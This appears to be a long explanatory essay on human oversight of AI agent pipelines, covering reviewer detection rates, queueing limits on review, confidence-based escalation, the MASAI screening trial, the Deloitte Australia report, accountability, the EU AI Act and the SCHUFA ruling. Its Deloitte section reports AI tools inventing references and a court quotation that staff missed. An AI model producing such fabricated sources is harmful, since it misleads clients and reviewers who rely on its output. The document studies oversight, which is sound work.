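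Some people think the problem will pass as users learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its user has to follow a whole plan as it runs. That is a good reason to expect slower learning, but the jump from 28% to 51% in the coding experiment suggests people can adapt quickly if somebody shows them what they missed.

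### Four ways to help reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies without testing them. Four could fit easily into an analysis pipeline.

Reviewers could make their own judgement before they see the agents' report. The billing manager, for example, could write down roughly how many customers she thinks left in March. If she writes 400 and the report has 4,000, she has a specific reason to look further. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which interfaces that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance. Those experiments concerned advice on decisions, so they are only indirect evidence about long reports from several agents. Users may also dislike such interfaces.

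Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested showing reviewers evidence instead of a summary, and their linked display didn't raise the detection rate. The display may still be worth improving, because participants valued the list of assumptions and wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. Wang and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the proposed effects, the checks already made, the remaining uncertainty and the decision required. The coding experiment suggests adding a test whose result would differ if the finding were wrong. For the customer report, that could be a count of "lost" customers who paid a bill in April.

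Companies could plant known errors in agents' work to measure how many their reviewers catch, as the coding experiment did. The experiment also gave reviewers feedback after the first round, much like what a company could tell its own reviewers. The result is promising, but feedback is not yet a tested remedy because no comparison group went without it. A precise measurement requires many planted errors. If a reviewer finds 8 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because the share that people found ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

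Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same task, to limit fatigue and preserve skill. Neither experiment tested this. Moving people between tasks has a particular drawback in a company, because the billing manager's replacement may not know about the product move. Unaided practice would avoid that problem, since the same person could keep reviewing and occasionally build a table from scratch.

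A company could also record how long reviews take and look for reviewers who approve faster and faster. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also leave a report open without reading it.

### Steering instead of approving

All four remedies assume that agents finish some work and a person then judges it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that software developers did little live monitoring, but they set limits in advance and planned together with their agents. The paper counts both as oversight.

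Steering suits analyses whose aim changes along the way. Participants in the first web study often revised what they wanted once they saw partial results. When asked to approve an action, several wanted to propose an alternative rather than just accept or refuse.

*Treadstone* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for steering several agents at once through an interface that resembles a social-media feed. Agents post hypotheses, statistics and charts about a shared dataset, and reply to one another and to people. A post can support or dispute an earlier one, and tags mark it as evidence, a question, a hypothesis or an insight. The analyst steers by liking, replying to or dismissing posts, or by picking a suggested direction from a banner. Nobody has to wait for a turn, so she can leave the agents to work and read the feed later. Other views show how posts connect, who contributed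 what, and a summary of the session.

In the customer example, an agent might post within minutes that cancellations had jumped in March. The billing manager could point out the product move in reply. Under a final approval gate, she would see the same figure only after the agents had based an explanation and a discount offer on it.

Lee and colleagues report from a qualitative user study that the feed encouraged collaboration and left analysts in control, whereas work with an ordinary chatbot felt solitary. These findings describe how the work felt, so they can't be used to judge how many errors people caught. A busy feed could also become as tiring to read as Magentic-UI's log.

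Likes are also risky because they express interest in an idea, not evidence for it. If the sales director already suspects the price rise and likes every post about it, the agents may focus on that explanation and neglect the billing records. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever reviews a result should not benefit from its approval. A company that lets the director steer the agents could apply this principle by asking someone else to check the finding before it sends out discounts.

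## Breast-cancer screening: how much human reading a pipeline needs

In both experiments with planted errors, reviewers missed about half of them or more, and few companies have reviewers to spare. One response is to give people only the work most likely to be wrong. In the best-tested example, a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), software gave each woman's breast X-rays a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read them.

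The software is an image classifier that makes one kind of judgement about one kind of picture. A team of language-model agents also plans, searches and writes, so we can't infer its accuracy from the classifier's. The idea of allocating scarce human attention by risk does apply to agent teams, and so does the way the researchers tested it. They assigned women to the two methods at random, then waited two years to see which cancers each method had missed.

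### One reading or two

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every examination, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes these specialists as in short supply. In MASAI's other group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

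The trial enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The detection rates in the table come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field.

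| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers, total | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The AI-supported group needed 44.2% fewer readings. Reading every examination twice would take 200 readings per 100 women. The AI-supported group needed about 112, so roughly one examination in eight had a second reading.

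Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that the new method was at most 20% worse on interval cancers. Its rate was 0.88 times the standard one, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so it met that target because the upper limit was below 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 41% of the time. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts but may be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also describes the fall as non-significant.

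The higher share of cancers found at screening is statistically clearer, but whether it benefits patients is less certain. The published rates imply that AI-supported screening found roughly 75 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the remaining extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that standard screening would have found in a later round, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel believes the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

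MASAI also can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks on the images. In AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each examination with or without AI, AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The marks therefore plausibly account for much of MASAI's gain in detection, and the sorting for the saving in time.

The most important detail for a company is that a radiologist read every examination. The trial supports dropping a second review of low-risk work when the first reviewer has good software, but it didn't test letting work through with no review. ScreenTrustCAD, another study in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, comes closer to testing that. In that study, the software alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04.

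### The reviewer as a queue

Fewer reviews save working time, but they can save far more waiting time. Suppose that agents finish λ analyses a day, that a share q of them go to a reviewer, and that she can complete μ reviews a day. In a simple random queue, the mean time from escalation to the end of the review is

mean time = 1 / (μ − qλ)

With 12 analyses a day and a reviewer who can complete five, the times are as follows.

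| Share escalated | Escalations per day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 60% | 0.5 days |
| 1/3 | 4 | 80% | 1 day |
| 0.40 | 4.8 | 96% | 5 days |
| 0.41 | 4.92 | 98% | 12.5 days |
| Above 5/12 (0.417) | More than 5 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Raising escalations by 20%, from 4 a day to 4.8, makes the mean time five times as long, because a reviewer who is busy 96% of the time has almost no spare capacity to catch up after a bad day. If the company escalates half of its analyses, six arrive each day and the reviewer finishes five, so the backlog grows by about one a day for as long as the rule stays in place.

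The formula assumes that analyses arrive independently, at random times but at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that one reviewer takes the analyses in order, reviews every one, and works at a pace that doesn't depend on queue length. The result is a long-run average, so a company that starts with an empty queue will see shorter waits at first.

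Real pipelines depart from this in both directions. If every review took exactly a fifth of a day, the mean time at 4.8 escalations would fall from 5 days to 2.6. If the standard deviation of review times were twice the average instead of equal to it, as the formula assumes, the mean time would rise to about 12 days. Large variation is plausible. Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026), in *From Task Success to Productive Success*, measured how much text people and AI systems exchanged while working together, and found a 70-fold difference between travel-planning sessions of equal quality. (Those were joint sessions, so they are only a rough guide to reviews.)

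At 4.8 escalations a day, having a second reviewer share the queue cuts the mean time to clear an escalation from five days to about a quarter of a day, most of which is the review itself.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, uses the multi-reviewer version of the formula. A company therefore can't choose an escalation rule without also deciding how many people will handle the escalations. A review is also useless if it ends after the action has become irreversible, so under SARC's rules the software must refuse the action if no reviewer can respond in time.

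The least realistic assumption is probably the reviewer's constant pace. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at an AI's draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds a threshold. A longer queue makes her time more valuable, which raises the threshold, so she lets through drafts she would have checked on a quiet day. A manager who tracks only waiting time would not notice that she is checking less.

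### A company whose output tripled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completes. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

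| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers chose when to start using AI, so the tools may not explain the whole increase. In a stricter comparison, He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to the tools.

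The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. If each reviewer had kept to the old pace, people could have reviewed only about 43% of the pull requests. They reviewed 68%, largely by approving more of them without comment. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with a comment stayed at about three a month.

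Careful review of pull requests never returned to its old speed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took more than about 63 hours from the first piece of code to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The average pull request got faster again only because more of them bypassed careful review.

Yet the quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were busier in general after completing an AI-written change, but the increase was no greater for bug fixes than for new features. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, since their measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. Many of the reviews may have been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers may have replaced them adequately. Analysis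 pipelines also have fewer safeguards than software. A broken program often fails visibly, whereas a wrong explanation for customer losses may lead to a discount that nobody questions.

Other software projects show a similar decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the typical rate was 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it may come from a few very prolific contributors. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without explicit review.

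If agents' output keeps growing and the number of reviewers doesn't, the share of work that people can review has to fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) derives this for an institution that caps its reviewers' hours. If demand for review doubles every year, the share the institution can accept halves every year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, adding reviewers, slowing the system down or pausing low-priority agents. It also advises companies to decide in advance which work may skip human review, because otherwise tired reviewers will make that decision themselves by approving work without checking it.

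### Equal accuracy, unequal need for review

To decide which results can skip review, a company must be able to tell which are likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested how well agents' stated confidence identifies those errors. They gave 750 clinical audits to 16 agent systems. In each audit, the agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict, the evidence and a confidence score.

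If the score is high enough, the company accepts the verdict without review. Otherwise, a clinician checks it. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it and test it on another set. A system qualifies only if the lower confidence limit for the final accuracy, after review, reaches the target.

Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, so accuracy alone gives a buyer little reason to prefer either system. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. In the queue above, with 12 analyses a day and one reviewer, those shares would mean waits of about 3.4 days for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 days for Sonnet 5.

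The accuracy of the whole arrangement, which Chatrath and colleagues call its reliability, is

R = (1 − q)·a + q·h

where q is again the share escalated, a is the accuracy of the results that nobody reviews, and h is the share of escalated cases that are right after review. A useful confidence score raises a by sending the wrong results to people.

Suppose agents get 28 of 100 analyses wrong, the company escalates 30 of the 100, and reviewers correct half of the errors they see without making any correct analysis wrong. The number of errors corrected then depends on how many of the 28 are among the 30 escalated.

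| Confidence score | Errors among the 30 escalated | Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 20 | 10 | 82% |
| No better than chance | 8.4 | 4.2 | 76.2% |
| Misleading (agents are surest when wrong) | 4 | 2 | 74% |

All three rows involve the same number of reviews. If the score is no better than chance, the company would do just as well choosing cases at random.

The example also reveals a difficulty with h. With the useful score, reviewers end up right on only 20 of their 30 cases, because so many of those cases are hard. With the chance-level score, they are right on 25.8. Chatrath and colleagues' clinical study assumes a success rate for human review instead of measuring it, and they acknowledge that the rate may depend on which cases reach the reviewers. They suggest also publishing the lowest success rate at which a system would still qualify, which a hospital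 could then compare with its own clinicians' record. (The target of 76% is itself modest, since it allows nearly a quarter of the audits to be wrong.)

An inaccurate confidence score can still help decide which cases to escalate to a person. If an agent reports 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time, the company can raise the score below which cases are escalated, provided the agent's scores are lower when it is wrong. This threshold may stop working when a developer updates the model or users start asking different questions, so the company has to test it again.

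Scores can also fail on the errors that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of MASAI's software to past examinations from Norway. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version gave it to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening and 44.5% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers may have been invisible at the time of screening. Even so, a company that tests its confidence score only on errors its reviewers have caught is likely to overrate the score.

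Escalating to a human only when an agent or a tool flags a problem isn't enough either, because that rule would have missed more than two-thirds of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Checking what nobody escalated

Any escalation rule, including SmartPause, needs a fairly large random audit of the analyses it lets through. Finding no errors in 60 analyses rules out an error rate above about 5%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 analyses with no errors. Those figures assume the auditor finds every error. If auditors find only half, as in the experiments with planted errors, finding three errors in a sample of 100 suggests it contains about six.

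Audits use the same reviewers. In the example with 12 analyses a day and a third escalated, eight a day go through unreviewed. Auditing one in 20 of these adds 0.4 reviews a day, or about 100 in a working year. If the audits join the ordinary queue, the mean time rises from 1 day to 1.7. But nobody is waiting for the audited analyses, so the reviewer can do them in the fifth of her time that is free. When escalations reach 4.8 a day, she has almost no free time, and the audits are likely to stop just when she is under pressure to approve quickly.

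To show how many errors remain, the rechecked cases have to be chosen at random. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, reported in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, instead invited women whose mammograms had looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and gave half of those who agreed an MRI scan. This is a sensible way to find missed cancers with few scans, but it can't show how many cancers remain among women with lower scores. A company could recheck the approved analyses with the lowest confidence to find errors, and a random sample to estimate how many are left.

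### What screening has and most business analysis lacks

Screening is an unusually good setting for risk-based review because the cases are so alike. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. Radiologists ask the same question about each image, and the developers of MASAI's software had more than 200,000 scans to build and test it with, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity*. By contrast, a company may ask only once a year why customers are leaving, and next year's question will involve different products, tables and causes, so a confidence threshold that worked for one analysis may be wrong for the next.

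Screening also has an outcome that eventually becomes known. Within two years, many of the cancers that the radiologists missed have caused symptoms or led to a diagnosis, including those in women with low risk scores. The follow-up therefore serves much the same purpose as an audit, and it covers every woman in the trial. In the customer example, by contrast, cancellations might fall after the company gives everyone a discount, but only because customers have stopped moving from the old product to the new one. The director would take the fall as proof that the analysis was right.

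Testing a new review rule for analyses could take far fewer cases than MASAI, which needed more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are rare. If one analysis in five is faulty, a company could show that the rule reduces the share to 15% with about 900 analyses in each group. Establishing which of the 1,800 were faulty would be harder, since an expert may have to repeat each analysis from the original data.

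Demand forecasting is one of the few business analyses that meet both conditions, since companies make thousands of similar forecasts and soon learn the actual sales. A retailer could run its own version of MASAI by randomly splitting its products into two equal groups. Planners would review forecasts for the first group under the existing rules and for the second only when the software is uncertain. After a few months, the retailer would know whether the second group's forecasts were worse and how many hours its planners had saved.

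## A flawed government report: who answers for an analysis

A trial can show how many errors a review rule lets through, but someone still has to explain any error that reaches a client and bear the consequences. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia had to do this after giving the government a report that cited nonexistent books and attributed to a judge words that appear in no judgment. Officials later released much of the correspondence, so the case is unusually well documented.

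The documents describe AI tools that Deloitte's staff used for particular tasks, not a multi-agent pipeline. The case is still useful because qualified professionals delivered an analysis whose checks had failed, which can happen whether a chatbot or a team of agents made the mistake. No client report by a team of agents that failed in 2026 seems to have as detailed a public record. The nearest parallels are experiments such as the one by Kirgis and colleagues, in which nobody relied on the agents' papers.

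### What Deloitte delivered

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that penalises people on welfare who miss obligations such as appointments. Deloitte had to compare the system's computer code with the law and the department's policy, then deliver a statement of assurance and a final report. According to CFO Dive, the contract was originally worth about A$440,000.

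Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released. The employment department had agreed in advance to one use, in which tools based on ChatGPT, running on its own cloud service, helped to analyse the code. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

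The department had a chance to look at the references before delivery. Correspondence released by DEWR (2025) shows that on 1 July 2025 an official emailed Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", nine of which were broken links. The email's timetable gave Deloitte one day to address comments before it delivered the report on 4 July. Following the links could not have exposed the invented works that later caused trouble, because the references to them had no links.

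### How the errors came out

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story. The Australian Financial Review questioned the department and Deloitte on 22 August.

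That same day, Deloitte told the department that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the newspaper asked about a passage in the main text that quoted a judge in the Amato case, a 2019 test case about welfare debts that the government had calculated automatically. The report attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of court orders that have no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this the more serious error because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

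Deloitte's account of what had gone wrong changed over the following weeks.

| Date in 2025 | What Deloitte told the government |
|---|---|
| 22 August | The errors are limited to footnotes and the reference list |
| 2 September | AI tools caused errors in citations; staff reviewed the tools' output but missed some errors |
| 26 September | The citations and the summary of the court case needed correcting; the findings stand |
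| 14 October | "Appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" |

The last statement comes from the Deloitte chief executive's letter of apology to the department (Deloitte, 2025). It is compatible with the letter of 2 September if staff reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm required. Deloitte needs a better review process if reviewers followed the existing one and missed the errors, but if they skipped it, the firm needs a gate that blocks a report's release until somebody has completed the review.

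The department also disputed Deloitte's claim in the September letter that it had told the department the nature and cause of the errors. In a reply that DEWR (2025) released, a deputy secretary wrote that nobody had told the department that AI was the cause. She also noted Deloitte's admission that it had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI, and asked for the final instalment back.

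### What Deloitte corrected and repaid

The instalment was A$97,587.11, about 22% of the original contract value, and the department has confirmed the refund. Deloitte supplied corrected documents on 26 September, and the department published the new report on 3 October. In its covering letter, the firm mentions a new disclosure about the AI tools that analysed the code, but none about the tools that handled the citations and caused the errors.

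The replacement references also raise doubt about whether the original passages were written from sources. The original report cited one invented book six times, with different page ranges, and Deloitte proposed the same real book chapter for all six, without page numbers. Deloitte also replaced an invented article about choice and responsibility in social security with a real one about the structure of the information commissioner's office, plus a second source. Someone who had written those passages from a source could normally have gone back to a particular page. Rudge believes the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" that nobody had read. Deloitte maintained that the findings never depended on the faulty references.

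Even a dedicated check of the references missed errors. The department's staff went through them one by one and couldn't find several more, including a speech by a judge whose name seems to combine those of two real people. They also noticed that the report gave the wrong number for an ombudsman's investigation, but they flagged the mistake in two footnotes and marked the same reference "accurate" in two others. They recorded whether each source exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

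Deloitte wrote that it gave the tools a complete list of sources, which doesn't explain how the citations came to include works that don't exist. The released documents don't show who reviewed the output or for how long. Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed the review that confirmed the findings. In December 2025 the finance department was still reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025), and no outcome appears to be public. A briefing in the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026) mentions no breaches of the supplier code, but its count covers only consultancy contracts worth at least A$2 million. The report's web page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), records another corrected version on 3 February 2026 without listing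 the changes.

### Causing an error, preventing it and answering for it

Asking who was responsible for such an error raises at least three questions: whose action produced it, who could have stopped it, and who has to explain it and bear the consequences. The answers can be different people.

| | Caused the false references? | Could have stopped them? | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Yes, by Deloitte's account | No | Nobody |
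| Staff who used the tools | In part, by asking a text generator to complete citations | Yes, by looking the works up | Deloitte |
| Partner in charge | Not known | Yes, by requiring proof of that check | Deloitte |
| Deloitte | Through its staff | Yes, by blocking delivery without the check | The department |
| The department | No | Perhaps, since it saw a draft | Parliament and the public |

The partner's row shows why the distinction is useful. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the partner, whom it doesn't name, is leaving the firm. The departure is a consequence for someone who was answerable for the report, but it doesn't show that the partner used the tools or even knew that others had.

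An AI model can contribute to an error, and a developer can change it afterwards, but it can't pay a refund or lose a career. Using a team of agents would add rows to the top of the table but wouldn't change the last column. A transcript audit like the one in the X-ray experiment could help fill in the first column by tracing who introduced an error, but the last column depends on contracts, professional rules and law.

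Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, add another group, the people who are affected without having had any say. They distinguish this group from the person or institution that delegates a task and from those who operate the system. In the Australian case, these are welfare recipients, whose payments depend on the system that Deloitte reviewed, but the refund went to the department. Zhu and Cai argue that affected people need their own ways to learn of a problem, contest it and obtain a remedy.

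### The moral crumple zone

A firm could satisfy the last column of the table by appointing somebody to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over a system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

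One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. When a light in the control room went out, the operators thought a valve had closed. The light showed only whether the valve had received the command to close, and the valve was stuck open. The operators made mistakes, but the instruments had misled them. Public accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on human error.

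This description fits Deloitte's staff poorly. They chose to use the tools, could read the output and could have looked up a book title in a minute. Whether it fits the partner is harder to judge, because that depends on what the staff had disclosed. It could fit much better in a long agent pipeline. Someone who receives a finished report from five agents and has ten minutes to click "approve" has little control over its contents, but their name will appear in the log beside the approval.

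Somebody should still sign the analysis. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which many officials contribute to a decision and each can truthfully point to somebody else. Agents make this worse because some of the contributors are software. Without a signatory, the client of a faulty analysis may hear that the model misread a table, that its developer had warned of such errors, and that the analyst only typed the question. Unlike a committee or a piece of software, a named person also has a reason to insist on checks beforehand.

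These two arguments are compatible. Elish objects to blaming people for what they did not control, while Thompson is concerned with cases where people had control but no one answers for the result. An organisation can avoid both problems by giving the person who signs enough control to deserve the blame. The practical question is how much control that requires.

### What a signature has to rest on

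A reader learns something from a signature only if the signer would have withheld it from a bad analysis. This can be put in numbers. Before the review, the odds that an analysis is sound are (1 − p) / p, where p is the chance that it contains an error. Approval multiplies those odds by

(1 − f) / (1 − d)

where d is the reviewer's detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. With the figures used for the value of an oversight point (p = 0.2, d = 0.6, f = 0.05), the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 9.5 to 1. The chance that an approved analysis is faulty is then 9.5%, down from 20%. If the reviewer finds only 30% of errors, it is still 15.6%.

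If a person approves everything, d = 0 and f = 0, so the factor is 1 and a signed analysis is exactly as likely to be wrong as an unsigned one. The same is true if the person objects at random, because then d equals f. A signature carries information only if the signer can object and does so more often to bad work than to good.

The first of these needs authority. If the report has to go out on Friday whatever the reviewer thinks, the detection rate is effectively zero, however many errors she sees. Authority includes protection from the consequences of refusing. A junior analyst who is formally allowed to stop a report will seldom do so if her manager will resent the delay.

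To tell good work from bad, she needs evidence, competence and time. She needs access to whatever would look different if the finding were wrong, such as the sources, the raw table or the log, because the report itself may look the same either way. She also needs the competence to recognise the difference. Rudge spotted the invented book at once because he knew the field, while an official checking links had no reason to suspect it. Reviewers are under pressure to approve quickly and are prone to automation bias, so an organisation should reserve time for checking in advance instead of hoping that they will find it.

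Meeting one of the four conditions doesn't make up for missing another. An expert with a free week but no access to the data can't detect a wrong count, and neither can a novice with full access. Meeting all four doesn't guarantee a good result.

A signer also needs some of this evidence after approval, because someone who can't trace a figure to its source can only repeat what the report states. Zhu and Cai say that before an organisation delegates more, it should have evidence of provenance, failure detection, safe recovery and limits on what a system may do, among other things. They also warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control", and the same caution applies to an "approve" button.

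### The sales director's signature

In the customer example, the sales director has final approval over a report that attributes the loss of customers to a price rise. Suppose she has an hour to read it before a meeting.

She clearly has the authority, since no discount goes out without her, but she falls short on the other three conditions when it comes to the count of lost customers, which is the claim that is wrong. An hour may be enough to read the report, but it isn't enough to rebuild the count from the billing records, which she doesn't have in front of her. She knows the market well but has never worked with the billing database, so a table of cancellations would look normal to her.

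If she signs, and the company gives discounts to thousands of people who were never going to leave, her position will be close to the one in Elish's case. She will have signed off on a count that she had no means of checking. But she will have had some control, because she could have asked who had checked it and refused to act until she had an answer.

One solution is to split the signature by claim, so that each person vouches for something they can judge. The billing manager signs the statement that the customers counted as lost have stopped paying. The director signs the definition of a lost customer and the decision to offer a discount. An analyst might sign the statement that the evidence supports the price rise as the cause of the losses.

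Splitting responsibility can bring back the problem of many hands, since each signer may assume that the others have covered the gaps. The director should therefore also answer for the whole, but only by confirming that someone competent has signed each claim the decision depends on. She can do this in an hour. If a claim has no signature, she can hold back the discount or state openly that nobody has checked the claim.

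### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 writes similar conditions into law for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

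Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The organisations must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months.

Article 26 names two of the four conditions, authority and competence, and much of Article 14 concerns a third, evidence. Neither article mentions the fourth, time, although "necessary support" could reasonably include it. A regulator checking whether oversight was real might start by asking how many cases each person handles in a day.

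The duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with listed uses, such as ranking job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and deciding who may receive or keep public benefits. The second is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates and that need an outside assessment, such as some lifts and toys. A system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow preparatory task, but not if it profiles individuals.

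The analysis of why customers leave is in neither group, because it studies customers as a whole and recommends a discount. A European equivalent of Deloitte's review probably wouldn't be in either group, although a system that decided whether to cut a person's benefits would. So the Act wouldn't have required a meaningful sign-off in the two examples where one was most obviously missing. A company may still want one to protect itself.

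These duties were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to the regulated products a year later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. As of October 2026, neither article binds anyone.

### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed, with safeguards, if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or the law authorises them. For years an organisation could hope to avoid the rule by having a person make the final decision.

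The EU Court of Justice narrowed that route in December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, supplied information about her. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It explained the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The judges also reasoned that SCHUFA's reading would leave applicants without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe them one if it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one without knowing how SCHUFA had reached the score.

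The court looked at what the human step does, which is similar to testing whether a signature carries information. If a loan officer refuses everyone who would be refused on the score alone, her sign-off adds nothing to the score. The court didn't say how much reliance on the score is too much. A high rate of agreement can't settle that by itself, since a careful officer may agree with a good score nearly every time. Records of what she examined, and of cases where she departed from the score, would be better evidence.

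SCHUFA has limited consequences for agent pipelines. The case concerned a score about an individual that one company passed to another. One can reasonably infer that the same reasoning would apply to agents and an approver within one company, but the court did not decide that. A report about customers in general falls outside Article 22 because it involves no decision about a particular person.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

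Ben Green doubts that rules like these can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight. The evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight required, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice, override its good advice and misjudge its quality. Green also argues that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable, because they are based on the assumption that people can oversee them. An agency can adopt a doubtful system, point to the official who checks its output, and leave that official to take the blame.

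Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then be able to review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

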